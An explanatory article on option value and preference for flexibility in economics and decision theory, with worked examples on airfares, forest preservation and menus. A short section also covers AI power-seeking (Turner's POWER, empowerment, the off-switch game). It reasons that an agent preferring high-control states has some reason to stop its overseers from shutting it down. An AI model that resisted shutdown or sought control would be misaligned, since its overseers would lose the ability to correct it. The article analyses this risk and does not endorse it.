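# Keeping options open as an objective: the value of flexibility and the risk of agents that prefer control

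## What keeping options open means

Keeping options open means choosing now in a way that leaves more choices for later. A family moving to a new city might rent for a year before buying a house, and a firm might lease a machine instead of buying it. Economists and decision theorists have long studied what this flexibility is worth and when it is worth paying for. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the same question for machines that pursue goals, and some now ask whether such a machine would resist the people who run it to keep its own options open.

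Buying a refundable airline ticket is a simple example of keeping options open. Airlines may attach different restrictions to different tickets, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* explains, so the same flight can have both refundable and non-refundable fares. According to Ohio State University's *What is the difference between refundable and non‑refundable airfare?*, staff should normally buy the non-refundable fare because it is usually the cheapest, but a department may pay more for a refundable one when, for example, an employee's schedule changes often.

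An agent's *option set* is the collection of alternatives it will be able to choose from later. (An agent is anything that makes choices, whether a person, a firm or a machine.) A week before departure, a traveller with a refundable ticket has an option set of two alternatives, flying or staying at home with the money back. Economists also call an option set a menu or an opportunity set, and Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, counts any non-empty selection from the possible alternatives as one. *Flexibility* is having a larger or more varied option set at a later time. *Commitment* is its opposite, a choice now that removes alternatives from the later set. Commitment comes in degrees. A non-refundable ticket removes the option of getting the money back, but a traveller who cancels generally gets a credit, which at Ohio State is good only for university business on the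 same airline and only until it expires.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) defines an individual as having this preference when they consider every set of options at least as good as any smaller set contained in it. This definition assumes that extra options may add nothing but never do harm, which is questionable. Foster points out that larger sets offer an advantage only if the added options have some value and the effort of deciding among them does not outweigh it.

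"Flexibility" can also mean that a plan copes with surprises without further decisions, which Mandelbaum (2013) calls robust flexibility. In Mandelbaum's example, a factory can run on either of two cost curves. One reaches a lower minimum cost, while the other varies less when the quantity produced is higher or lower than expected. A manager who picks the flatter curve need not decide anything afterwards, whereas a refundable ticket is useful because it lets the traveller decide again.

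### What an option is worth to someone with a goal

The price of a refundable fare doesn't reliably show how much the refund is worth. In *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines*, Escobari and Jindapon (2008) split the difference between refundable and non-refundable fares into the value of refundability and a mark-up that a monopoly airline charges customers who will pay more. A traveller deciding which ticket to buy needs a measure of the refund's value that does not depend on the airline's pricing.

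The usual one is *expected utility*, the average of an agent's utilities over possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight. A utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. In symbols, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who may take an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, while leaving it behind has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella.

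The same arithmetic applies to the tickets. Suppose the fixed fare is 300 dollars and the refundable fare is 450, and money stands in for utility. If the airline gives no credit for cancelled trips, the fixed ticket always costs 300. The refundable ticket costs 450 if the traveller flies and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 405 with a one-in-ten chance of cancelling and 225 with an even chance. The two fares break even at a cancellation probability of one third, and the right to a refund is worth nothing to a traveller who is certain to fly. If the airline gives a credit for cancelled trips that is worth 200 to the traveller, the break-even probability rises to 0.6, because the fixed ticket is now less of a commitment.

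*Option value* is the value of being able to decide later instead of committing now. It depends on what the agent expects to learn in the meantime. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, build this into their account of why people hold liquid assets or delay irreversible investments. Option value also depends on how much better some outcomes are than others, which a ranking alone doesn't show. In the umbrella case, changing the utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella at home then scores 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

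Most formal work on flexibility starts from expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists difficulties with it, including risk aversion, imprecise probabilities, goods that are hard to compare and infinite values.

### A world of three rooms

A ticket involves one decision now and one later, but a robot, or a person over a career, faces a long chain of decisions, each of which changes the options available for the next. The standard model for such chains is the *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between *states* by taking *actions*. Each action has a known probability of leading to each possible next state, and these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. The textbook chapter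 *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent, so a robot's environment might include its own battery.

Suppose a building has three rooms: a study, a hall and a cellar. A robot in the study can stay or go to the hall. From the hall it can stay, return to the study or enter the cellar. The cellar door locks behind it and there is no other exit, so in the cellar it can only stay. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls a state terminal if every action there leads straight back to it, so the cellar is terminal.

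A *policy* is a rule that sets the action the agent takes in each state. With two possible actions in the study, three in the hall and one in the cellar, the building allows 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 policies. Comparing these policies requires a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state and so represents the agent's goal. Some treatments, such as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assign the number to the move between states instead, but the simpler form is enough here.

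The last ingredient is the *discount rate* γ, often called the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward for each step of delay. The agent's total is the reward now, plus γ times the reward one step later, plus γ² times the reward two steps later, and so on. When γ is close to 1, rewards far in the future count almost fully. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86. It also offers another interpretation of γ, in which the agent behaves as if there were a probability of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step.

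Now suppose the robot starts in the study and receives a reward of 1 for each step there, 0 in the hall and 2 in the cellar. It can stay in the study forever, or cross the hall to the cellar and remain there behind the locked door. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 10 for staying and 17.2 for leaving, so the robot does best to give up every other room permanently. At γ = 0.4, the totals are about 1.67 for staying and 1.53 for leaving, so it does best to stay in the study. Leaving is better only when γ is above 0.5, which means that a far-sighted robot locks itself in and a short-sighted one does not. If the cellar's reward were 0, the robot would have no reason to leave the study at any value of γ. Whether an agent should keep its options open therefore depends on the reward function as well as on which choices it can undo.

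### Why an agent might prefer more options

An agent may prefer a state with more options because the options help it reach a goal it already has. It may also value options for themselves, or a designer may have made them its objective. These reasons can lead to the same behaviour at first and different behaviour later.

Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who could become a teacher or a civil engineer. If Jill is sure to prefer engineering and cares only about the job she ends up with, a menu with only engineering is as good for her as a menu with both. If she is unsure which she will prefer, the longer menu is better because she can take whichever career she turns out to prefer. She then values the extra option *instrumentally*, as a means to a good career. But Jill might also think it matters that she chose engineering rather than having it as her only option. In that case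 the longer menu is better even if she is sure to prefer engineering, and she values the extra option for itself.

An observer who sees only which menu Jill picks cannot tell these motives apart. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) illustrate this in *Ranking Sets of Objects* with two objects, x and y, where x is better. Someone who ranks a choice between the two above x alone, and x alone above y alone, may value freedom of choice itself. They may instead suspect that their tastes will change, or that x may no longer be available when they choose.

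A machine may also have this preference because someone put it there on purpose. An engineer could reward the robot, at each step, with the number of rooms it could occupy one step later. The reward is 3 in the hall, 2 in the study and 1 in the cellar, so the best policy is to walk to the hall and stay there. Researchers have devised subtler objectives of this kind, including *empowerment*, the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) illustrates it with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy trained on this objective moves the robot uphill, where it has more options.

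When the cellar gives a reward of 2 and γ is 0.9, a robot with that reward function gives up the other rooms at once, because it values them only instrumentally, while the room-counting robot stays in the hall whatever the cellar contains. Even an instrumental reason may be weak compared with an agent's other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank to get it.

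### More options, better options and options within reach

"More options" can mean several things, and arguments about flexibility go wrong when they switch between meanings. Suppose an airline offers two vouchers, one good for any of twenty flights to Chicago on the same afternoon and the other for a single flight to Chicago, Lisbon or Nairobi. The first voucher offers more options but much less variety. The extra Chicago flights don't help a traveller who may need to be in Lisbon next month. Foster similarly observes that an agent may need only one very good alternative if its possible future preferences are much alike, but needs a varied set if they differ widely.

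Sets of options also differ in the *quality of their best option*. A voucher for one flight, to exactly where the traveller wants to go, offers the least choice but may still be the one to take. Under what economists call the indirect-utility criterion, a set is only as valuable as its best option, so alternatives the agent would not choose are irrelevant.

The count depends on how far ahead one looks. In the three-room building, a robot in the hall can be in any room after one step, while a robot in the study needs two steps to reach the cellar. The hall therefore offers more options over one step but the same number over two. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that an agent maximizing empowerment will generally act differently if it looks a short way ahead than if it looks further.

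People most easily overlook *reliability*, which is how dependably the agent can bring each alternative about. A standby voucher may list a hundred flights without guaranteeing a seat on any of them. If reaching Lisbon is worth 100 to the traveller and a standby seat comes up three times in ten, that option has an expected utility of 30, so a confirmed seat to a city worth 60 is better. In the extreme case, the agent has no influence at all. If the robot's wheels were replaced with a moving floor that carried it between the study and the hall at random, it would still pass through different rooms but would not choose any of them. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) describes a similar system, which has only one available action and whose state keeps changing although the agent cannot steer it.

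### Control, and the people who oversee it

A *high-control state* is one from which an agent can reliably bring about a wide range of outcomes, and a high-control region is a set of such states. The definition depends on how varied the outcomes are and how reliably the agent can reach them, not on the number of options or how good the best one is. The hall is a high-control state compared with the rest of the building, but the cellar is not, however large its reward. Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which money provides and physical restraint takes away. Their measure, *POWER*, scores a state by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions.

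People who run a machine need options of their own. *Human oversight* is people's ability to observe, correct, retrain or shut down an artificial agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls for real-time monitoring and the power to override what an agent does. It adds that speed and scale make this hard in practice, that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on such agents, and that oversight takes away some of the benefit of having an agent that works unsupervised. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) is more concrete, requiring that a person be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. Each of these is part of the overseer's option set, and an irreversible act by the agent can remove several of them at once. An overseer who is asked for approval only after the agent has acted has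 no control over that act.

A machine that has been shut down is much like the robot in the cellar, in that it can take no further action that makes a difference. A machine that prefers high-control states therefore has some reason to prevent the people in charge from switching it off. How strong that reason is, and whether the machine's other goals would outweigh it, depends on what those goals are and how the machine came to have them.

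## The value of waiting when a choice cannot be undone

A robot that enters the locked cellar cannot use anything it learns afterwards. In the 1970s, economists worked out the loss from such an irreversible step for decisions about wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favor developing land too soon because it leaves out what the owner would learn by waiting.

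### Developing land now or later

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out a simple version of the model. An owner decides how much of a tract to develop in each of two periods, and land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The owner knows the benefits for the first period but not for the second. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always all or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann ask how the first decision should change if the owner will learn the second period's benefits before making the second decision.

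The model also assumes that the owner learns the same amount whether or not they develop first. Fisher and Hanemann think this is reasonable for a wild species, because people discover its uses through research, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption fails if, for example, only drilling can show whether a field holds oil. An owner who leaves the field alone then learns nothing, so wanting to learn is a reason to drill early.

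Suppose developing a forest now pays 60 and developing it a year later pays 56, both in today's money. Preserving it for good is worth 100 if a survey finds a valuable plant there and 0 if it doesn't, and the two results are equally likely. The owner has four plans to compare.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 60 |
| Preserve forever | 50 |
| Wait a year, then decide without having learned anything | 56 |
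| Wait a year, learn what the forest is worth, then decide | 78 |

An owner who waits but learns nothing still expects 50 from preserving the forest, so they develop it for 56. An owner who learns the survey's result preserves the forest if it is worth 100 and develops it if it is worth 0, for an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56 = 78. Waiting for the survey is the best plan, but a conventional analysis compares only the first two plans and recommends developing at once.

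The difference between the last two plans, 78 − 56 = 22, is the *quasi-option value*, the value of learning to an owner who has not developed yet. Arrow and Fisher chose this name to distinguish it from an older "option value" that depends on people's dislike of risk, as Fisher (1997) recalls in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The forest's owner gains from waiting even if they care only about the average payoff.

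Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a perennial relative of corn that a search found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at 3.111 billion dollars and those of preserving it at 0.763 billion. But a successful new crop could be worth as much as 6.82 billion, and the chance to find out whether it would succeed has an option value of 0.328 billion. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than this option value.

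Estimates from real decisions are scarce, and they differ. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002). Quasi-option value justified some extra conservation there, but it mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems, such as estimating what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample is small, and survey answers may not match what people would really pay.

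### Why 22 and 18 are both right

The economists Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, compare an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a set price. A firm that builds a factory it cannot resell uses up its option and can no longer wait to see how prices move. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* suggests that governments may encourage investment more by keeping policy stable and credible than by offering tax incentives.

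The *Dixit–Pindyck option value* is the best the decision maker can do if they can wait and learn, minus the best they can do if they must act now or never. For the forest, this is 78 − 60 = 18. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how this figure relates to the quasi-option value of 22. Waiting is worth 28 more than preserving the forest forever. Learning accounts for 22 of this, and the right to develop next year, even without learning anything, accounts for the other 6 (56 − 50), which Traeger calls the simple option value. Subtracting the project's *net present value*, the 10 the owner would gain by developing now instead of never, leaves 28 − 10 = 18.

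An owner who has already ruled out developing this year should pay up to 22 for the survey's result, while one who would otherwise have to make a final decision today should pay up to 18 for permission to postpone.

Mixing up the two can lead to a bad decision. Suppose developing now paid 75. The net present value would be 25 and the quasi-option value 22, so an owner who compared only these would develop. But waiting would be worth 78, more than the 75 from developing now. Traeger's rule is to add the simple option value to the quasi-option value, which gives 28 here, and to develop immediately only if the net present value is higher than that total. The Dixit–Pindyck value is quicker to use. If it is above zero, the owner should wait. If it is zero, they should develop now if the net present value is positive and never develop if the net present value is negative.

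The two values are sometimes equal. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and returns either 2 or 0 with equal chances, so investing now, or later without learning anything, is worth nothing on average. All the benefit of waiting then comes from learning, and both values equal half the discount factor for a year's delay. If the successful return is 4 instead of 2, investing now is worth 1 on average, and the two values differ. Waiting is then better only if the discount factor is above two thirds.

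Fisher had argued that the two values are always equivalent. His derivation subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the value of developing now, which appears in both. This is valid only if developing now is not the best choice in either. For the forest, developing now is the best choice when no information will come, so the cancellation gives 22 instead of the correct 18. Terminology adds to the confusion, because the OECD's preferred definition of quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, which gives 18 for the forest rather than 22.

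### Why free information does no harm

The quasi-option value cannot be negative, because of a theorem that Good (1967) proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why people should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence when one based on less may be just as correct for the evidence it uses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

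*Good's theorem* concerns an agent who can either choose among several acts now or first make a free observation and then choose among the same acts. The expected utility of observing first is at least as high. Write P(e) for the probability of each possible result e, and EU(A | e) for the expected utility of act A once the agent has learned e. The theorem is then

max over A of Σ P(e) × EU(A | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × [max over A of EU(A | e)],

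where both sums run over the possible results. The left side is the value of choosing now, when one act has to serve for every result. The right side is the value of choosing after the observation, when the agent can fit the act to the result.

To prove the inequality, let A* be the best act without the observation. Whatever the result, the agent can still choose A*, so the best act given that result has at least as high an expected utility as A*. Averaging over the results gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the agent learns. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state separately, which will do at least as well as one that must apply the same regime everywhere.

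For an owner who has already put off developing, the left side is 56 and the right side is 78. The theorem does not determine whether the owner should put it off in the first place, because waiting lowers development's payoff from 60 to 56.

As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, the proof also requires that making the observation does not change the thing observed. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that they will revise their probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but then picks the worst act available.

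Whether to accept free information also depends on the decision theory. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by how good the outcomes are likely to be given that the agent does it, even if the act is only a sign of those outcomes and not their cause. Skyrms considers a person who may take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible 1,000 dollars. A fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it expected the person to leave the 1,000 behind. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside the box, because they know that after looking they would take the 1,000 as well, whatever they saw, and this is evidence that the box is empty.

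Some counterexamples do not depend on a predictor. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader does better not to look. One could reply that this information has a drawback, the lost suspense.

That reply doesn't work against Ahmed and Salow's example of an unmarked clock, whose hand points in one of 60 directions. A quick look narrows the position to three neighbouring numbers, with the true one in the middle. The looker may bet on odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the number is 53, the look leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the looker bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so it is better not to look. Good's proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence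 never overlap, but here they do. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that it is disputed whether people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is.

These cases are unusual, and none of them gives a landowner reason to ignore a survey. But one assumption, that whoever gets the information will use it well, is often false in practice.

### When waiting is worth nothing

Uncertainty is a reason to keep an option open only if waiting may bring information. If no information will come, the quasi-option value is zero, and the owner who waits ends up with 56 instead of 60. The OECD likewise says that delay brings no benefit if the ignorance "cannot be resolved".

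Information is also worthless if it could not change the decision. Suppose the survey has a 55% chance of being right, whether or not the forest is valuable. Even after a favourable result, the expected value of preserving is 55, which is still less than 56, so the owner will develop regardless of what the survey finds. The survey has value only if its accuracy exceeds 56%. If a different forest would be worth either 100 or 70 when preserved, its owner should preserve it forever and has no use for a survey, even though they are unsure of its value.

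Sometimes the information is useful but adds less than the delay takes away. With a survey that is 60% accurate, the owner preserves after a favourable result and develops after an unfavourable one, for an average of 58. The survey adds 2 to the value of waiting, but developing now still pays 60. Waiting is better only if the survey is more than 64% accurate. With a perfect survey, waiting is better even if delay causes a large loss, as long as developing next year pays more than 20.

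Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Some people argue for postponing controls on greenhouse gases because the science is improving and money spent on controls cannot be recovered. The OECD points out that warming continues during the delay and may be impossible to undo. Either choice gives up some options, so choosing between them on grounds of flexibility requires estimates of what each would give up and how much people would learn while waiting.

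### When the prospect of learning favours the less flexible choice

Intuitively, people who expect to learn more later should keep more options open now. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. For an all-or-nothing choice like the forest, it follows from Good's theorem. Developing now is worth 60 no matter how much the owner would learn by waiting, while better information can raise the value of waiting but not lower it. So an owner who would wait for a poor survey would also wait for a good one.

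The effect of expecting better information is less simple when the first choice is a matter of degree. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a test based on how much a slight increase in the first-period choice adds to the agent's prospects, and how that gain varies with what the agent comes to believe. The prospect of better information raises the first choice if the gain is a convex function of those beliefs (one that curves upwards) and lowers it if the function is concave. If the function is neither, the direction depends on the details of the information.

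In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. As expected, a planner who will learn more leaves at least as much farmland intact as one who will learn less. Saving more money now also keeps options open, because it allows every later spending plan that saving less would, and others. But the prospect of learning about future returns can lead a person to save less.

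Suppose, for example, that a person has 100 to spend over three periods. Money saved from the first period to the second keeps its value. Money saved from the second to the third either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal chances. The person may learn which will happen either before or after deciding how much to spend in the second period.

If the utility of spending c in a period is √c, the person saves 71.9 in the first period when the news comes late and 73.8 when it comes early. If the utility is −1/c, they save 71.1 when the news comes late and 70.3 when it comes early. Early news raises expected utility in both cases, consistent with Good's theorem, but in the second case it leads the person to save less and so leave themselves fewer options.

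Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, attribute the difference to how willing the person is to move spending between periods. A person who does not mind uneven spending holds money back to profit if the return turns out to be high. A person who wants steady spending uses news about the return mainly to divide money better between the second and third periods. Those periods then need less money, so the person can spend more in the first.

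Narain and colleagues accept this exception but think the irreversibility effect holds more widely than Epstein's results suggest. Epstein also studied a firm that must choose its machinery before it learns its product's price but can hire workers afterwards. Early news leads some firms to buy more machinery and others to buy less, which seems to be another exception to the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that more machinery does not always mean more flexibility. They measure flexibility by the range of output a firm can still produce, and find that the firm with less machinery has the wider range when workers can easily replace machines. By that measure, both kinds of firm choose the more flexible option.

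This defence depends on picking the right measure of flexibility for each problem, and it does not answer the savings case. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) later found that the effect of future information is generally ambiguous, and they identified all the models in which it is not. The classic models in this literature all belong to that group, so their agreement is weak evidence about decisions in general.

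### Options for a whole society

The forest's value was uncertain because nobody knew what grew there. A decision maker may also be unsure of their own future tastes, or of what is morally right or valuable. If a society may come to understand ethics better, an irreversible step could prevent it from acting on what it learns, just as clearing the forest would. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that because people may be badly confused about what would make the future good, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. Human extinction would permanently end that ability. MacAskill (2022), in *What We Owe the Future*, similarly advises people who are unsure how to help the long-term future to build up options and learn more, and warns against any one set of values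 becoming permanent.

One objection is that an option is worth only what future deciders would do with it. The forest's owner expects 78 from waiting because they trust themselves to preserve the forest if it is valuable and develop it if it is not. A society that waits leaves the decision to other people, who may learn nothing about ethics, may ignore what they learn, or may have no say because a few powerful people decide for them. In terms of Good's theorem, the society cannot be certain that whoever receives the information will choose the best act.

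In the forest example, suppose the owner's successors will know what the forest is worth but will make the better choice only with probability r, whichever value it has. Waiting is then worth 28 + 50r, so it beats developing now only if r is above 0.64. If r is one half, waiting is worth 53, less than the 60 from developing now or the 56 from developing next year regardless of the forest's value. Making the successors more reliable is therefore valuable too, since raising r from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 5 to the value of waiting. The same arithmetic applies to the off-switch game, a model of whether a machine should let a person switch it off, with the person's judgement in place of the successors'.

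Successors may also be least reliable when their choices matter most. Avoiding extinction preserves the option of correcting a future that goes badly, but a future is more likely to go badly if the people in charge have bad values or if nobody is in control, and in either case the option is unlikely to be used. If the successors would preserve the forest whatever they learned, they would choose correctly when it was worth 100 and wrongly when it was worth 0. Waiting would then be worth 50, the same as preserving the forest forever with no option.

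## Choosing between sets of options when future tastes are unknown

People are often as unsure of what they will want as the forest's owner was of a fact about the forest. Someone who books a table for a dinner three months away may know exactly what the restaurant serves but not what they will feel like eating. Kreps's 1979 theorem identifies which rankings of menus such a person could have.

### A diner who may want fish or steak

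Suppose a diner must pick a restaurant now but won't order until dinner. By then they will have one of two equally likely tastes. The table shows the utility of the best dish on each menu under each taste, and the average across the two tastes.

| Menu | If they fancy fish | If they fancy steak | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Steak only | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Fish and steak | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

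The restaurant with both dishes is worth 2.5 more than the fish restaurant. This is another case of Good's inequality, in which the free observation is the diner learning their own taste before ordering. A diner who had to order when booking would order fish, and the longer menu would be worth only 7, the same as the fish restaurant.

The value of an option depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose a kitchen can also cook chicken, which is worth 8 to the diner under either taste. Chicken is the best single dish to commit to, since fish alone is worth 7 and steak alone 6. But adding chicken to a menu that already has fish and steak gains nothing, because under either taste the diner prefers one of those two dishes to chicken.

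### Kreps's theorem

Kreps considers a person who ranks all the menus that can be made from a finite set of alternatives. Write A ≽ B if the person thinks menu A at least as good as menu B, and A ∼ B if they think the two equally good. A ∪ B is the menu with everything in A and everything in B. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The ranking is complete and transitive. The person can compare any two menus, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
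2. A menu is at least as good as any of its subsets. If B ⊆ A, then A ≽ B.
3. If adding B to A gains nothing, adding B to a larger menu that contains A also gains nothing. If A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

The second condition is the preference for flexibility. Under the third, if adding chicken to a set containing fish and steak does not make the set better, then adding chicken to a set containing fish, steak and lamb must not make that set better either.

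Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a set of possible tastes s, and a utility U(x, s) for each alternative x under each taste, such that the person ranks menus by

V(A) = Σ over s of [max over x in A of U(x, s)].

The formula takes the value of U for the best alternative on the menu under each taste, then adds up these values. Turner and colleagues' POWER does much the same with reward functions in place of tastes. Probabilities do not appear separately because U already includes them, so for the diner, each U is half the number in the table.

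One direction of the proof is easy. Adding options to a menu cannot lower any of the maxima, so condition 2 holds. If adding B to A raises none of the maxima, adding B to a larger menu that contains A raises none either, so condition 3 holds.

The other direction requires constructing the tastes from the ranking alone. The cover of a menu A consists of the alternatives already in A and every other alternative that would not improve A if added on its own. By condition 3, adding the whole cover at once also gains nothing, so the cover is as good as A. Each cover then gets one taste, which gives utility 0 to everything inside the cover and the same positive utility, called the taste's weight, to everything outside it. Under this taste, a menu's value is the weight if it contains at least one alternative outside the cover, and 0 otherwise.

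The last step is to choose the weights. A menu M gets nothing from a taste exactly when the taste's cover contains all of M. M's own cover is one such cover, and conditions 2 and 3 imply that any other is strictly better than M. So one can set the weights level by level, starting with the best menus. At each level, the weights of the better covers are already known, and only the weight of M's own cover is left to choose. One chooses it so that the total weight M misses is the same for all menus at that level and greater than for any better menu. V(M) is then the total weight that M gets. Nehring (1999) later gave a simple proof by a different method, conjugate Möbius inversion.

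The diner ranks the menu with both dishes first, then fish alone, then steak alone. Neither dish makes the other redundant, so the construction yields one taste that values only fish and another that values only steak. If the fish taste has a weight of 2 and the steak taste a weight of 1, the three menus are worth 3, 2 and 1. These values rank the menus in the same order as 9.5, 7 and 6, although they come from different tastes.

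The theorem represents a preference for flexibility but does not show that anyone ought to have it. Condition 2 assumes that preference, though only in a weak form that even a diner who is certain to want fish can satisfy.

The formula also doesn't show whether a person values options as a means to something else or for their own sake. If someone always prefers the longer menu because they enjoy choosing, the formula assigns them several tastes even if they know exactly what they will order. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, distinguish the flexibility interpretation of the formula from normative interpretations, which matter to those who think opportunities are good in themselves.

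An argument that the diner ought to prefer the longer menu has to assume that the diner does not yet know their taste, that they will know it when they order, that they will order accordingly, and that what matters is getting what they then want. The conclusion then follows from Good's theorem. A diner who expects to be tempted by a dish they would rather not eat can reject the last assumption, and with it condition 2.

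### Different tastes behind the same ranking

Suppose a second diner thinks they are four times as likely to fancy steak as fish. If they fancy fish, which has a probability of 0.2, fish is worth 25 to them and steak 7.5. If they fancy steak, fish is worth 2.5 and steak 5.625. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives the same result as for the first diner (0.2 × 25 and 0.5 × 10 are both 5, for example), so the two diners value all three menus identically.

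A person may insist on a restaurant that serves steak because they will probably want it, or because they are unlikely to want it but would be very disappointed if they did and could not have it. An observer who sees only how people rank menus cannot tell which reason applies. The difference matters to a restaurant deciding how much steak to buy.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows that even the list of possible tastes is uncertain, using the example of a person who always prefers the longer of two menus. The dishes are fish, steak and pasta. On one account, the person has three possible tastes, each with a different favourite worth 2 and the other two dishes worth 1. Menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 4, 5 and 6. On another account, the three tastes are as follows.

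| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The menus are now worth 3, 5 and 6, so their ranking is the same. But no taste appears in both accounts, because every taste in the first account has a tie for second place and none in the second account has any ties.

### What lotteries add

Dekel and colleagues solve this second problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a restaurant offers fish or a "coin-toss dish", which is steak or pasta with equal chances. The owner could add another coin-toss dish, fish or steak. On the first account of the person's tastes, the menu's value would stay at 5. On the second account, a person with taste 2 would order the new dish, since it is worth 1.5 to them and the others are worth 1, so the menu's value would rise from 4.5 to 5. Whether the person values the addition therefore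 shows which account is wrong.

This works in general if each possible taste is an expected-utility ranking of lotteries and the person is indifferent to being allowed to randomise among the items on a menu. Under these and some technical conditions, if a ranking of menus can be represented by a finite set of tastes, that set is unique.

With three dishes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and under expected utility the lotteries that are equally good for a given taste lie on a straight line. A menu can therefore be drawn as a region with one straight edge for each taste. Pushing out an edge adds lotteries that are better only under that edge's taste. If the person prefers the larger menu, that taste must be on the person's list of possible future tastes.

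Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes want fewer options. Their additive formula gives each taste a positive or negative weight. A negative weight means that the person would rather not be able to satisfy that taste. They may fear temptation, for example, or they may be negotiating and do better if the other side knows that certain concessions are impossible. With menus of plain dishes, the same ranking can be represented with either a positive or a negative weight on a taste. If the menus contain lotteries instead, the ranking determines the sign, so an observer can tell in which circumstances the person wants flexibility and in which they want commitment.

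They also make it possible to compare people. If Bob would pay for an addition to a menu whenever Ann would, then he wants flexibility for every taste for which she does.

A corrigendum by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) fixed errors in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by strengthening two axioms. The additive formula with positive weights did not need this repair. It holds if the ranking satisfies a continuity condition, does not rank all menus equally, and meets conditions 1 and 2 and *independence*. Independence requires that if one menu is better than another, it remains better after both are mixed with the same third menu in the same proportions.

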